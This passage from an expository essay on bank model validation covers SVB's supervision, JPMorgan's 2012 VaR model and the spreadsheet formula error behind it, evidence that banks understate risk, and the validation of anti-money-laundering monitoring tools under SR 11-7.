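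A better economic-value model probably would not have saved SVB, because people had already ignored a decent one. Better validation might have helped if someone had been able to block the April change and force a discussion of why the bank was over its limit, which is what SR 11-7 meant by effective challenge. Supervisors could have forced that discussion too. By the time SVB failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, and the oldest dated from June 2019. At least three concerned models: the loan-loss method, the liquidity stress test and the interest-rate simulation. With so many findings open, managers could easily treat one about a simulation as another item on a compliance list.

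Supervisors began drafting a memorandum of understanding after the August 2022 downgrade but had not finished it when the bank failed. The memorandum would have covered governance, liquidity and several other programmes. Staff had spent part of the drafting period considering whether to wait for the results of further examinations.

### What outsiders could not see

The public knows all this because the bank failed. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) explained that the agency normally keeps such letters confidential and was releasing these because the events were exceptional. Much of what is public about the OCC's handling of JPMorgan's risk model likewise came out only after the model had contributed to a huge loss. Cases like these are a biased sample, because when an examiner's finding led a bank to fix a bad model in time, there was no failure to investigate and the letter stayed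 confidential.

The SVB review acknowledges its limits. Federal Reserve staff wrote it in under seven weeks, when they already knew that the bank had failed. They had not supervised SVB, but they were judging their own institution. An assumption that looks absurd after a run may have looked only optimistic to supervisors in January 2022, when they had dozens of other things to read.

*Parsing the Content of Bank Supervision* (2016), by Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham, Beverly Hirtle and David Lucca of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, goes beyond case studies by analysing the text of the Federal Reserve's confidential findings. It reports that the number of findings rose with a bank's size, especially among the largest and most complex banks, and fell with its profitability and the quality of its loans. These results help show where examiners concentrated their criticism, but not how many bad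 models they missed, because a missed model produces no finding.

Confidentiality also made it harder for supervisors to act on what they knew. Greg Becker, SVB's chief executive, sat on the board of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which supervised SVB. ABA Banking Journal (2023) reported that senior officials considered removing him after discussing a downgrade of SVB. They left him on the board, partly because removing him might have signaled to the market that the bank was in trouble.

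## JPMorgan's 2012 risk model and the review that approved it

In January 2012, nine months after the agencies issued SR 11-7, JPMorgan Chase approved a new value-at-risk (VaR) model for its Chief Investment Office. The office's measured risk fell by half overnight, and its traders then made much larger bets. The bank withdrew the model in May, and the bets lost at least $6.2 billion that year. The fullest account is the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), for which staff collected nearly 90,000 documents. It quotes at length from a report that a task force of the bank's managers had published two months earlier.

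### A portfolio over its limit

The Chief Investment Office (CIO) managed about $350 billion of excess deposits. Alongside its conservative investments, it traded credit derivatives, which work like insurance against companies failing to pay their debts. The buyer of this protection pays a regular premium and gains if investors come to expect more defaults, while the seller collects the premium and gains if investors come to expect fewer.

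The Synthetic Credit Portfolio grew from $4 billion at the start of 2011 to $51 billion at the end of that year and $157 billion at the end of March 2012, according to an exhibit in the hearing record of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. These figures are net amounts of debt insured, not money the bank had invested.

In 2011 senior managers told the CIO to reduce its risk-weighted assets, a total that counts riskier assets more heavily and determines how much capital a bank needs. On 22 December Javier Martin-Artajo, who oversaw the portfolio's traders, sent the head of the CIO, Ina Drew, a plan to cut the total by $13 billion. He expected $7 billion of the reduction to come from changing the models that measured the risk, and only $2 billion from cutting positions. The change to the VaR model was the smallest of the model changes, at $500 million.

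The CIO's VaR was a 95% measure, so losses should exceed it on about five trading days in a hundred. According to the OCC's lead examiner at the bank, JPMorgan calculated it by averaging the results of the worst 33 of the previous 264 trading days. If daily results follow a normal distribution, that average lies about 1.65 standard deviations from the mean, as does the 95% point.

The CIO had a VaR limit of $95 million, and the whole bank had a limit of $125 million. On 16 January 2012, purchases of protection pushed both over their limits, and the bank stayed over for four days. The bank's written policy required a unit over its limit to start cutting its exposure immediately unless everyone responsible for the limit approved an exception.

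Irvin Goldman, the CIO's chief risk officer, told John Hogan, the bank's chief risk officer, that traders were adding offsetting positions to reduce the CIO's VaR and that, "most importantly", a new model would soon cut it by 44%, to $57 million. Three days later the bank's risk reporting group asked Hogan and the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, to raise the bank-wide limit to $140 million until the end of the month, by which time it expected the new model to be in use. Both men replied "I approve". Dimon later said that he could normally make such a decision in seconds, relying on his risk managers. The Senate staff found no significant action to reduce the VaR apart from changing the model.

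### A model built for the trading desk

Patrick Hagan, the CIO's senior quantitative analyst, wrote the new model. He had a doctorate in applied mathematics and had worked at Los Alamos, but he had never designed a VaR model before. He worked with the traders, and Martin-Artajo supervised him. Keith Stephan, a member of the CIO's risk staff, had designed the old model. JPMorgan said it was somewhat unusual for a business unit's employee to build the model that measured the unit's risk, but that it broke no bank policy. Hagan said he adapted the model in two months from another he was already writing, and that he felt "rushed".

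JPMorgan said it changed the model to prepare for new international capital rules and because it considered the old one too cautious. Hagan had some evidence that the old model was too cautious. In the previous year the bank had no daily losses above its 95% VaR, when it should have had twelve or thirteen. If each of 250 days carries an independent 5% chance of an exceedance, the probability of having none is about three in a million, so the old VaR does look too high. But Hagan was citing the bank's overall record, which does not show that this one portfolio's VaR was too high, or by how much.

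In his written description of the method, Hagan called it "decidedly conservative" and predicted higher results. The results were instead lower, generally by about 20% on his account. He could not say exactly why, because he had never fully understood the old model. Without an explanation for the difference, his testing was incomplete.

### Two weeks from breach to approval

Martin-Artajo forwarded Goldman's message about the remedies to Hagan and told him to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation and QR". QR was the bank's quantitative research team. The model validation reviewers belonged to the Model Review Group, which had to approve VaR models. The group was part of the bank's central risk division and did not report to the CIO. The bank's 2012 slides, *CIO Task Force Update*, described it as independent.

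The reviewers did find faults, some mathematical and some operational. They noted that Hagan calculated the VaR by hand in spreadsheets, a process they called "error prone". Each trading day he entered data into several spreadsheets, which often took hours. The task force, quoted in Dolfing (2024), described the method as copying and pasting from one spreadsheet to another. Hagan said the bank never gave him enough money for a database that would have entered the data automatically.

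The Model Review Group asked the CIO for plans to fix the problems, including an upgrade to automate the calculation, and for completion dates, but nobody set any. On 27 January staff agreed by email that, if the January tests looked all right, they should start using the model before the review was complete. The reviewers approved it on 30 January. The CIO never carried out the plans, and the task force found that neither the reviewers nor the CIO's risk managers had checked whether it had.

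What the reviewers left out mattered more than the faults they found. JPMorgan normally ran a new model alongside the old one for several months and examined any differences, but according to the task force, the reviewers did not compare the two sets of results. They did only limited back-testing, because the CIO lacked the data for more. The model also contained a component of Hagan's that they had neither tested nor approved. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found no sign that any reviewer asked why the new figures were so much lower.

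Under SR 11-7, a bank was to keep a model with significant deficiencies out of use, or allow it only under very tight constraints, until it had fixed them. JPMorgan instead gave the model full approval with action plans for future improvements, and did nothing when the CIO ignored them. The OCC later judged that the plans contained essential requirements that the CIO should have completed before approval.

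The task force found "some evidence" that the pressure had made the reviewers hurry, and that they may have been more willing to overlook operational flaws. JPMorgan denied that it had changed the model to give traders more room. A model expert at the OCC thought it "no coincidence" that the approval came just as the traders were adding to their positions. The December plan and the January emails make the OCC expert's view much more believable, although the traders may also have sincerely thought that the old figures were wrong.

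### From approval to withdrawal

When JPMorgan applied the new model to the CIO's positions as of 27 January, the VaR fell from $132 million under the old model to $66 million. A year later, when Senate investigators told Hagan the size of the drop, he mouthed the word "wow".

The bank kept the CIO's VaR limit at $95 million despite a recommendation to lower it to $70 million alongside the model change. Drew explained that "everything can't happen at once". Keeping the limit did as much damage as approving the model, because if a new model produces half the VaR for the same positions, an unchanged limit permits roughly twice the risk. With a $70 million limit, the CIO would have been close to the limit on the model's first day, and the traders would have had to stop or ask for another exception.

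Instead they sold protection on a huge scale, and the portfolio tripled in size by the end of March. The CIO did not exceed its VaR limit again while the new model was in use. Under the old model, it would have been over that limit continuously from mid-January and would have pushed the whole bank over the bankwide limit in February, March, April and May. The Senate staff put the usual gap between the two models' figures at 30% to 50%, but one of their footnotes shows a wider gap on 6 April, when VaR was $68 million under the new model and $192 million under the old one.

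The bank had another warning from its Comprehensive Risk Measure, which estimates how much a portfolio could lose over a year in very bad markets. The estimate for the CIO rose from just under $2 billion on 4 January to $6.3 billion on 22 February. Peter Weiland, the CIO's chief market risk officer, wrote that the new numbers looked "like garbage". C.S. Venkatakrishnan, who ran the bank's model risk group, replied a few days later that the model had not changed and that the traders' larger positions explained the increase. Martin-Artajo disputed that explanation as well.

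The $6.3 billion estimate is close to what the bank eventually lost, but the match deserves limited weight because the estimate described an extreme year and the portfolio kept changing. It matters more that the two measures moved in opposite directions. VaR covers an ordinary day and the other measure covers a terrible year, so their amounts need not agree. But VaR had halved while the other measure had tripled, and a bank that used one as a benchmark for the other would have had to find out why.

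Drew stopped the trading on 23 March. According to *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C* (Metrick, 2019), she had learned that the portfolio had breached a different limit the day before, one on losses from widening credit spreads. Newspapers reported on the trades in April, and Dimon at first called the story a "tempest in a teapot". On 10 May he announced that the bank considered the new VaR model inadequate and had gone back to the old one. JPMorgan had barely tested the new model, though GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR* took the loss as a reminder that "even the best models can fail".

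Dimon told Congress that the new model had allowed the traders to take more risk and "contributed to what happened". The OCC went further and said that without the hurried approval the traders would have had to reduce their risk. That is uncertain, because JPMorgan had already raised the limit once when the portfolio outgrew it, and managers disregarded several other measures that showed the danger. Still, with the old model in place, Dimon and Hogan would have had to approve repeated exceptions for four months, and one of them might eventually have asked what the traders were doing.

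### Dividing by the sum

After the bank withdrew the model, its task force reported an error in the spreadsheets. Estimating a VaR requires a measure of how much market rates usually move in a day. Some of the rates in Hagan's model were hazard rates, which express how likely a company is to default, as implied by credit derivative prices. The spreadsheet calculated the relative change in each rate by subtracting the old rate from the new one and then dividing. Hagan had meant to divide by the average of the two rates, but according to Forensic Legibility's *Case 088*, an anonymous case study, the formula divided by their sum.

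Take a hazard rate that rises from 0.9% to 1.1%. The difference is 0.2 and the average is 1.0, so the rate has moved by 20%. The sum is 2.0, so the faulty formula gives 10%. The sum of two numbers is always twice their average, which means that the formula halves every movement, whether up or down:

intended: (new − old) ÷ ((new + old) ÷ 2)

actual: (new − old) ÷ (new + old)

Volatility is the standard deviation of these movements, so if every movement is half its true size, the volatility is halved too. The task force likewise concluded that the error had probably halved the estimated volatility and so reduced the VaR.

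The evidence doesn't show that this one formula caused the whole 50% drop in January. The task force could not establish when the error entered the calculation or exactly how much it reduced the VaR, and Hagan's model also differed from the old one in other ways. Hagan said he did not notice the spreadsheets' faulty results until April or May.

The error could have survived without anyone planting it, because it halved the volatility and so gave the traders the lower VaR they wanted. If the formula had doubled the volatility instead, the CIO's VaR would have jumped and the traders would have quickly demanded an explanation. The 2011 guidance had warned that model users are less likely to challenge results that favor them.

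### Which check would have caught it

| Check | What JPMorgan did | Would it have exposed the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the theory (conceptual soundness) | Reviewers found mathematical problems and accepted a promise to fix them | Probably not, because the intended formula was sound |
| Test of the formula on known inputs (process verification) | Hagan ran his own spreadsheets and often changed formulas, with weak controls | Yes, within minutes, if someone repeated the test after each change |
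| Comparison of the old and new models on the same positions | Reviewers did not compare the results | It would have shown the gap and prompted a search for the cause |
| Back-test against daily profits and losses | Reviewers did a little, for lack of data | Yes, within about ten weeks of trading |

The ten weeks in the last row come from a calculation that assumes the error cuts a correct 95% VaR in half and that daily results follow a normal distribution. Losses then exceed the VaR on about 20.5% of days instead of 5%. A validator who rejects any model with six or more exceedances in 50 days will reject a correct model about 4% of the time and pass the faulty one about 4% of the time. The regulators' yearly test of a 99% VaR is far less reliable at detecting a model that fails at twice its stated rate, because that fault is much smaller and a 99% VaR produces fewer exceedances to count.

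Ten weeks after 30 January, though, the traders had already built their positions. A back-test on past data would have avoided the wait, but the CIO did not have enough data. A test on known inputs takes little time or effort. Someone enters 0.9 and 1.1, expects 20% and sees 10%. But the test catches only errors that are present when it is run, so a single test is soon out of date if the spreadsheet's formulas change often.

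The failure to compare the two models was the hardest to excuse. The comparison required no new data, and everyone involved knew roughly what it would show, because Goldman's message and the request to raise the limit both gave a predicted reduction of 44%. They treated the gap as the new model's main benefit, but a reviewer should have started by asking Hagan to explain it. He could have replaced the old calculation with the new one part by part and recorded how much the VaR changed at each step. If the error was already present, this would have led him to the volatility figures. A researcher who replaces one probe with another can similarly run both on the same text and explain the cases where they disagree.

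The reviewers were competent enough to provide effective challenge. They recognised the spreadsheets as a source of error before the error did any known harm. Their incentives are harder to judge. They had no stake in the portfolio, but the traders were pressing them to finish, and nobody in the emails urged them to take more time. Delay would have meant either another breach or another request to the chief executive.

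The reviewers' main weakness was their lack of influence. They had the formal power to refuse approval, but they used it only to ask for plans without deadlines. The CIO's risk staff should have supported them but mostly promoted the new model. Stephan, the chief market risk officer in London, had designed the old model, yet he recommended that the CIO keep to its current limit while it pursued approval of the replacement. The task force found that some CIO risk managers did not feel independent enough to ask hard questions. CFO, citing the task force's report, adds that the CIO's chief risk officer was new in 2012 and "was learning the role" while the traders built the positions.

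### The OCC's silence and the orders that followed

In January 2012, JPMorgan sent the OCC copies of internal emails showing that the CIO had exceeded its limit and that a new model would soon reduce the measured risk. The OCC asked no questions. No procedure required an examiner to respond, because banks needed the OCC's approval for models that calculated their required capital but not for VaR models used in internal risk management. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations criticised the OCC for not questioning the bank and recommended that regulators investigate models that substantially lower a bank's measured risk.

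The OCC investigated after the losses became public. In November 2012 it issued a matter requiring attention because JPMorgan was using several VaR models without a proper internal review and others without the required regulatory approval. It called the bank's management of VaR models "an unsafe and unsound banking practice", a finding that gave it grounds for a formal order. The agency's head capital markets examiner at the bank called the way JPMorgan had put the model into operation "shocking".

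On 14 January 2013 JPMorgan accepted a consent order from the Federal Reserve, and its main banking subsidiary accepted one from the OCC. The company said in its *Form 8-K* (2013), filed two days later, that many of the required actions matched its own task force's recommendations and that it had completed or begun some of them. A board committee asked for more systematic reports on model approvals and on how managers responded when a business exceeded an important limit. The board also cut Dimon's pay for 2012 to $11.5 million, from $23 million the year before.

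JPMorgan was fined in September and October 2013. Dolfing puts the total at $1.02 billion, including $300 million to the OCC. The fines were for much more than a bad model. The SEC, which polices what companies tell investors, found that the CIO's valuation control group had been ineffective. This group was responsible for checking the prices that traders put on their positions, and its weakness helped keep the full first-quarter losses out of JPMorgan's accounts.

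JPMorgan revised the portfolio's VaR model again in September 2012, and bank officials said this reduced the whole bank's VaR by 20%. The Senate staff saw the change as part of a pattern. The reduction alone proves little, since a better model can easily produce a lower figure, but after the events of January a reviewer had good reason to ask for a written explanation.

### Did other banks understate their risk?

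Other banks had the same reason as JPMorgan's CIO to want a lower number. Under the Basel rules, large banks may use their own estimates of risk to calculate how much capital they need. For a loan, a bank estimates the probability that the borrower will default, and a formula turns this into a capital requirement. A lower estimate reduces the requirement, so every bank that uses the method benefits from being a little optimistic.

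In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig tested whether banks acted on this incentive. German banks moved their loans from the older fixed rules to their own models in stages, so for some years a bank could have loans under both systems, and the researchers could compare similar loans under the two. The banks' models predicted default rates 0.5 to 1 percentage point below the actual ones. Loans made under the banks' own models also defaulted more often than loans under the fixed rules, even though they carried lower capital requirements.

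The study's most damaging finding is that banks charged higher interest rates on the loans their models rated as safer. This suggests that lending staff knew about the extra risk and priced it in. An honest forecasting error would have lowered the interest rates as well as the capital requirement.

Several banks often share one large corporate loan, and each separately estimates the borrower's chance of default. Matthew Plosser and João Santos compared these estimates in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (2014). Banks with less capital tended to give lower estimates than the other lenders to the same borrower. Across a portfolio, the difference was as large as one percentage point, enough to improve the capital ratio on a typical set of loans by as much as a third. The estimates from banks with less capital were also less closely related to the interest rates on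 the loans.

*The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (2017), by Taylor Begley, Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Kuncheng Zheng, is the closest parallel to JPMorgan's case for trading books. The researchers counted how often banks' losses exceeded their own VaR figures. This happened substantially more often in the quarter after a bank's equity fell, particularly if the bank had a large trading business or the whole financial system was under strain. One objection is that turbulent markets could both reduce a bank's equity and push its losses above VaR, without any dishonesty. The researchers partly answered this by using a jump in the Basel capital penalty, which sharply changes how profitable it is to understate risk for banks in otherwise similar positions.

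Banks' models can also differ for innocent reasons. One bank may estimate the default rate for the coming year and another the average over an economic cycle. Some banks collect debts more successfully than others, and banks hold different collateral. Defaults among good borrowers are also so rare that luck alone creates large differences. Suppose two banks each have 1,000 borrowers with a true default rate of 0.1% a year. Over ten years each should expect ten defaults, but one could easily see seven and the other thirteen. The second bank would then estimate nearly twice the risk of the first, even though both had used their data correctly.

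Chance does not explain why the banks with the least capital produce the low risk estimates, or why they charge interest as if the risk were higher. A shortage of skilled modellers at weak banks might explain some of it, but their errors should include overestimates as well as underestimates.

A sudden change in the market is often enough to explain losses that exceed VaR. Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m* reports that these exceedances at large US banks reached their highest level since 2021 in the volatile second quarter of 2025, after the announcement of new American tariffs. Goldman Sachs had the largest such losses, $153 million and $142 million on two days. Even in calm markets, a correct 99% model would have two or more exceedances in about 13% of quarters, so two in that quarter are weak evidence of a biased model. O'Brien and Szerszeń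 found that banks overstated their VaR outside the crisis, which also counts against the idea that banks always understate it.

None of these studies looked at how banks had validated the models. The European Central Bank's Targeted Review of Internal Models, finished in 2021, came closer because it examined models that banks had already validated and supervisors had approved for use. Its teams carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 large banks and recorded more than 5,800 deficiencies, or about 29 per investigation. Corrections and supervisory limits raised the risk-weighted assets for the reviewed models by about 12%, or €275 billion.

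The ECB still concluded that banks could keep using their models once they had addressed the findings. A count of deficiencies gives a missing document the same weight as a wrong formula. The 12% includes safety margins that supervisors added for uncertainty, so it does not measure how far the banks had understated their risk.

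## Money-laundering monitoring and the growth of paperwork

By counting the loans that defaulted, researchers could show that German banks' credit models were too optimistic. A bank that searches its customers' payments for money laundering has nothing comparable to count. Many banks nevertheless validated their search software under SR 11-7, and much of that work turned into checking files and procedures.

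### From a payment to a report

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and later rules require American banks to look for signs of money laundering and other crimes. Banks report what they find to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. According to GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022), a bank must file a suspicious activity report if one or more related transactions involve at least $5,000 and the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money comes from illegal activity. Banks must also report most cash transactions above $10,000, suspicious or not.

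Large banks process far too many payments for people to read, so software screens them first. A typical system applies a set of rules to every account. One rule might look for repeated cash deposits just under $10,000, because criminals split up cash to avoid the automatic report. When a customer crosses the rule's threshold, say three such deposits in ten days, the system creates an alert. An investigator then examines the account and decides whether to file a suspicious activity report. The investigator often finds an innocent explanation, such as a restaurant depositing its takings.

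Compliance staff set many thresholds by judgment, drawing on past investigations. If they lower this threshold to two deposits, the system will catch more launderers, but it will also flag many more law-abiding restaurants.

ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025) puts the number of suspicious activity reports at 4.7 million in the 2024 fiscal year, or 12,870 a day. Financial institutions filed about 2.3 million in 2019, and banks filed roughly half of those. The count alone cannot show whether institutions were catching more crime or filing more often to protect themselves.

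### Why banks seldom learn whether they were right

A report's usefulness depends on what investigators did with it, but GAO found that law enforcement agencies largely did not collect data on how they used the reports or whether the reports affected a case. The FBI and the tax authorities hold copies of the database and search it on their own systems. An agent who finds a helpful report there has no routine reason to tell FinCEN, so FinCEN can't tell the bank that its report helped.

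Congress tried to fix this in a 2021 law that ordered the Department of Justice to publish yearly statistics, including how often reports contributed to arrests and convictions. None of the agencies the department contacted supplied those statistics for its first report. The second report had more data, and GAO has since closed its two recommendations as implemented. But GAO (2024) found that the government did not collect comprehensive data on financial crime across agencies, which makes it hard to know whether efforts against it work.

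Investigators do use the reports. In a survey for GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), more than 72% of personnel at six federal law enforcement agencies said they had used Bank Secrecy Act reports in investigations. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank critical of the reporting system, points out that a suspicious activity report started only 11.7% of the tax authorities' criminal investigations, or about 300 of the 2,631 it estimates for 2025. But many other agencies use the reports, and a report can help a case that began another way. Neither percentage would help a bank decide whether its rule about cash deposits works.

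Even perfect feedback on filed reports would leave out the crimes that the system missed. A bank can look for those by having people read a sample of transactions that produced no alert, but the arithmetic is discouraging. Suppose that a bank has five million such transactions a month and that 1,000 of them are laundering, or 0.02%. The chance that a random sample of n transactions contains none of the 1,000 is approximately:

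P(none) = (1 − 0.0002)^n

A sample of 1,000 transactions has an 82% chance of containing no missed laundering, so the validator will usually find nothing and may conclude that the system misses very little. To have a 95% chance of finding even one case, the bank would need people to read about 15,000 transactions and recognise any laundering in them.

Banks can improve their odds of finding missed cases by sampling just below a threshold, which compliance staff call below-the-line testing. If a rule flags customers who make three deposits, they investigate customers who made two. This works well for testing a threshold, but it can't uncover a method of laundering that none of the bank's rules cover. A researcher using a probe to detect rare deception in an AI model would also find few missed cases in random samples, and could do better by examining cases where the probe nearly fired.

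### What validators checked instead

The Bank Policy Institute (2021), which represents large banks, described in a letter to regulators how its members had adapted the three elements of validation to monitoring tools. The letter argues for lighter treatment of these tools, but its account of the work is unusually detailed:

| What SR 11-7 asked for | What a validator could do for a loan model | What banks reported doing for monitoring tools |
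|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | Ask whether theory and data support the predictors of default | Read the written justification for each rule, check the settings against the bank's own risk assessment, and confirm that the right data reach the tool |
| Ongoing monitoring | Compare the model with a second model | Monitor the alerts and sample transactions that produced none |
| Outcomes analysis | Compare predicted defaults with actual ones | Look for rules that never fire, count the alerts that led to reports, and review how staff write, approve and archive reports for managers |

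Some of these substitutes are valuable. If a bank fails to send its wire transfers to the monitoring tool, the tool will never flag one, and a validator who traces the data will find the gap without knowing anything about actual crimes.

Other substitutes are much weaker. Counting the alerts that led to reports measures how often the bank's own investigators thought an alert deserved one. If the bank also sets its thresholds from past investigations, it uses the investigators' opinions both to set the rule and to test it. The count can also mislead because, as the Bank Policy Institute noted, investigators sometimes file a report for reasons unrelated to the rule behind the alert. A review of how the bank archives its reports does not measure how many launderers the tool catches.

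The Consumer Bankers Association (2021), another trade group, admitted that banks could validate that a monitoring model functioned properly but could not test its results for accuracy. The industry did not agree on how much testing was possible. UBS (2021) wrote that monitoring tools would not be subject to back-testing because they identify patterns for investigation and make no predictions. The American Bankers Association (2021) thought below-the-line testing could serve as a back-test.

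### The 2021 statement and the replies

By 2021 bankers had complained for years that examiners applied SR 11-7 too rigidly to money-laundering monitoring systems. In April the Federal Reserve and the two other bank supervisors responded with the *Interagency Statement on Model Risk Management for Bank Systems* (2021). They wrote that the guidance was not a set of "templates" or requirements, and that each bank could decide whether a monitoring system counted as a model. A simple tool that flags every wire transfer above a certain value probably did not. Banks could make less important changes to a model without validating it again, and the supervisors did not expect banks to run two sets of tests for the same purpose.

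The supervisors also acknowledged that banks might lack the information about outcomes that the normal tests require. They still described it as prudent for a bank to test its thresholds periodically and to have someone independent validate that the system was detecting potentially suspicious activity. They did not explain how the validator could establish this without that information.

The OCC (2021) and four other agencies asked at the same time for comments on how well the guidance suited these systems. Much of the public information about banks' experience comes from the replies. The respondents wanted less supervision, so their claims about its costs should be treated with caution.

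Delay was the most common complaint. The American Bankers Association wrote that examiners often required a bank to run a new system alongside the old one for six to twelve months or longer. Some bankers told the association that they postponed or abandoned changes when they weren't sure whether validation would be required. One bank had about 60 monitoring rules that together counted as one model, and its examiners expected it to validate every rule. The Consumer Bankers Association warned that months of extra review could cause banks to miss opportunities to report useful information. However, one regional bank told the American Bankers Association that validation had caused no delays, because its validators reviewed new rules in an acceptable time.

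JPMorgan's case shows why examiners value parallel runs, but the American Bankers Association sensibly suggested running the old and new systems on past transactions instead. That would show within days or weeks where the two systems disagree, although it would not show how well the new one handles new laundering methods.

None of the five letters discussed here gives a dollar figure for validation. The American Bankers Association blamed high prices on too little competition among outside validators and on the special liability insurance that consultants need. GAO's independent figure covers all Bank Secrecy Act compliance, which cost about 2% of operating expenses at the smaller institutions it reviewed and under 1% at the larger ones, and validation's share of that is unknown. Many of the smallest banks may have spent little on validation, since the Independent Community Bankers of America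 (2021) wrote that most community banks did not use advanced models and looked for suspicious activity in regular reports.

Critics complained that model validation duplicated the testing that compliance staff and auditors already did on the monitoring systems, adding "checkers checking checkers". None of the bankers the American Bankers Association consulted could find a case where the extra review had detected a problem or improved risk management.

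The Bank Policy Institute gave two examples of wasted work. The first involved testing whether the software that screens customers against sanctions lists can recognise disguised names. Banks had spent heavily on documenting its response to spellings such as "N0Rth K0Re@". The group argued that most hits involve ordinary variations of a name, but this is weak evidence because software that cannot recognise strange spellings will never produce hits for them. The test is also one of the few with a known right answer, since the original name is on the list and the software either flags the altered version or doesn't. The banks' better argument was that no real payment would contain such a spelling.

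Banks found it difficult to switch off a money-laundering rule even when it had led to very few reports, because they feared that examiners would see a loss of coverage. A bank can count the hours its investigators waste on a bad rule, but it can't show that it will still catch everything once the rule is gone, so without data on outcomes it is easier to defend adding a check than removing one.

The groups also disagreed about the remedy. UBS wanted the agencies to revise the guidance, while the American Bankers Association wanted them to leave it alone and add examples. The Consumer Bankers Association asked for a list of criteria, and a bank that met them would automatically be considered to manage its model risk well enough. Such a list would save banks time and reduce their uncertainty, but it would also encourage them to care more about meeting the criteria than about finding out whether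 their systems work. The agencies rescinded their statement in April 2026 along with SR 11-7.

### How a yearly review became a yearly validation

SR 11-7 distinguishes a review of each model "at least annually" from full validation "at some fixed interval". Some banks and examiners combined the two and treated full validation of every model as an annual requirement. In October 2025 the OCC issued Bulletin 2025-26 to tell community banks, which it defines as those with up to $30 billion in assets, that its guidance did not require full validation every year.

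The OCC wrote that people had sometimes understood the fixed interval to mean a year, so even small banks with simple models had carried out full annual validations. Some had set up their own modelling teams in case a vendor's model became unavailable, whether or not their risks justified the expense. The OCC promised not to criticise a bank solely for how often or how thoroughly it validated its models, as long as its choices were reasonable.

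The bulletin traces the mistake to the sentence about a fixed interval and does not mention the one about yearly reviews. The sentence about yearly reviews seems at least as likely a cause, because that is where the guidance specified a year, and a hurried reader could easily confuse "review" with "validation."

Not everyone misread the guidance. The American Bankers Association described one large bank, which it considered typical, that validated its models every one to three years depending on their importance and reviewed their performance annually. This was close to the practice described in the guidance. Large banks had specialists who knew the text well, while small banks were more likely to depend on a consultant or an examiner's remark.

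Incentives probably helped the stricter reading spread. A bank that validated every model each year spent too much money, but it never had to defend its schedule, as it would have if it had chosen three years. Examiners could also check the date of a validation in a minute, whereas judging whether three years is reasonable for a particular model takes much longer. Consultants who sell validations had no reason to object, since annual validation brought them more business.

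In a footnote to their 2021 statement, the agencies had already written that banks generally based the frequency of validation on risk. Four and a half years later, the OCC still thought it necessary to correct the misreading in a bulletin and repeat the message to its own examiners. The OCC gave no figures for how many banks had misread the guidance or what the mistake had cost them. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's summary, likewise says that banks' feedback and the OCC's comments pointed to overly prescriptive use of the guidance, especially at community banks.

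### Ritual or useful record

In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, studied how checks can fail to examine what they are supposed to check. The book deals mainly with Britain, where auditing had spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and local government. Power argued that auditors increasingly examined an organisation's own systems of control and looked less at the work itself. Organisations then changed their work to make it easy to audit. Audits reassured outsiders, although it was hard to say what they had achieved. When an audit failed, people usually demanded more auditing.

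Much of Power's description fits the monitoring of payments. Examiners read validators' reports, validators read compliance files, and neither group learns how much laundering the bank missed. But his description gives no way to tell an empty procedure from a useful one, since both leave a complete file. SR 11-7 did provide a test, which was whether validation had led the bank to change a model or the way it used the model.

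On that test, the bankers' failure to find a single improvement is damaging evidence. However, it comes from an American Bankers Association lobbying letter that does not report how many people were asked or how hard they looked. The bankers were also discussing only the extra review on top of ordinary compliance testing, which may already have caught the obvious faults. The same letter describes model risk staff adjusting thresholds after below-the-line tests, so at some banks at least, part of the work did lead to changes in a model.

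Earlier cases give mixed evidence on whether reviews change models. JPMorgan's reviewers recorded real faults in the 2012 model and asked for plans to fix them, but nobody set a deadline or followed up. Documenting faults without acting on them is close to what Power meant by ritual. In the European Central Bank's review of internal models, by contrast, the reviewers could impose remedies. They examined models that banks had already validated and found many faults that the banks' own validators had left in place. The resulting corrections and limits raised risk-weighted assets by about 12%.

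The case for documentation is that reviewers and later staff need it to check a bank's models and rules. Patrick Hagan lacked a description good enough to rebuild JPMorgan's old value-at-risk model. With one, he or a reviewer could have found out why his own model gave lower figures. If a bank uses a monitoring rule for ten years, the employee who chose its threshold may be long gone, and her successor needs to know which crime the rule was meant to detect and what tests supported the threshold.

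A written record also makes someone answerable. After Silicon Valley Bank failed, reviewers could examine the reasons it had given for its deposit assumption. Good records might also have resolved one of the banks' own complaints, because a bank that had written down why it introduced a monitoring rule could more easily show that a newer rule covered the same risk and switch off the old one.

Documentation matters most where outcomes are missing, because a reviewer who cannot check the results can still check the reasoning. But without outcomes, a worthless file can also go undetected for years. A validator can test a file by asking someone who did not write it to use it to reproduce the alerts from the same transactions. If that person can't, the file fails at its main purpose. Successful reproduction shows that the system does what the file describes, but not how many launderers the system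 misses. Much the same would be true of a file that documents how a researcher trained a probe.

There is little independent evidence on what validators achieve. GAO's audits are the best outside work on the reporting system, but they cover whether investigators use the reports, not whether validation improved them. The academic studies of banks' credit and trading models did not cover validation, and examiners' findings are mostly confidential.

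The Bank Policy Institute reported that some members treated nearly all of their anti-money-laundering tools as models, while others treated far fewer that way. A supervisor could use this variation to get better evidence. It could find banks of similar size that use the same vendor's software under different validation regimes, and compare how quickly they introduce new detection rules. It could also give each bank the same set of invented transactions, with known laundering patterns hidden among them, and count how many of the patterns the software flags.

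## Testing explanations of machine-learning credit models

Within a few years of lending, a bank knows which borrowers defaulted, but its staff may be unable to say why a machine-learning credit model rated them as it did. Rules that flag suspicious cash deposits are easier to understand, though banks seldom learn whether they work. Many banks turned to software that explains a credit model's outputs after training. Validators then had to check the explanations as well, because an explanation can be wrong or irrelevant to what the bank needs to know.

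### Why learned models were hard to review

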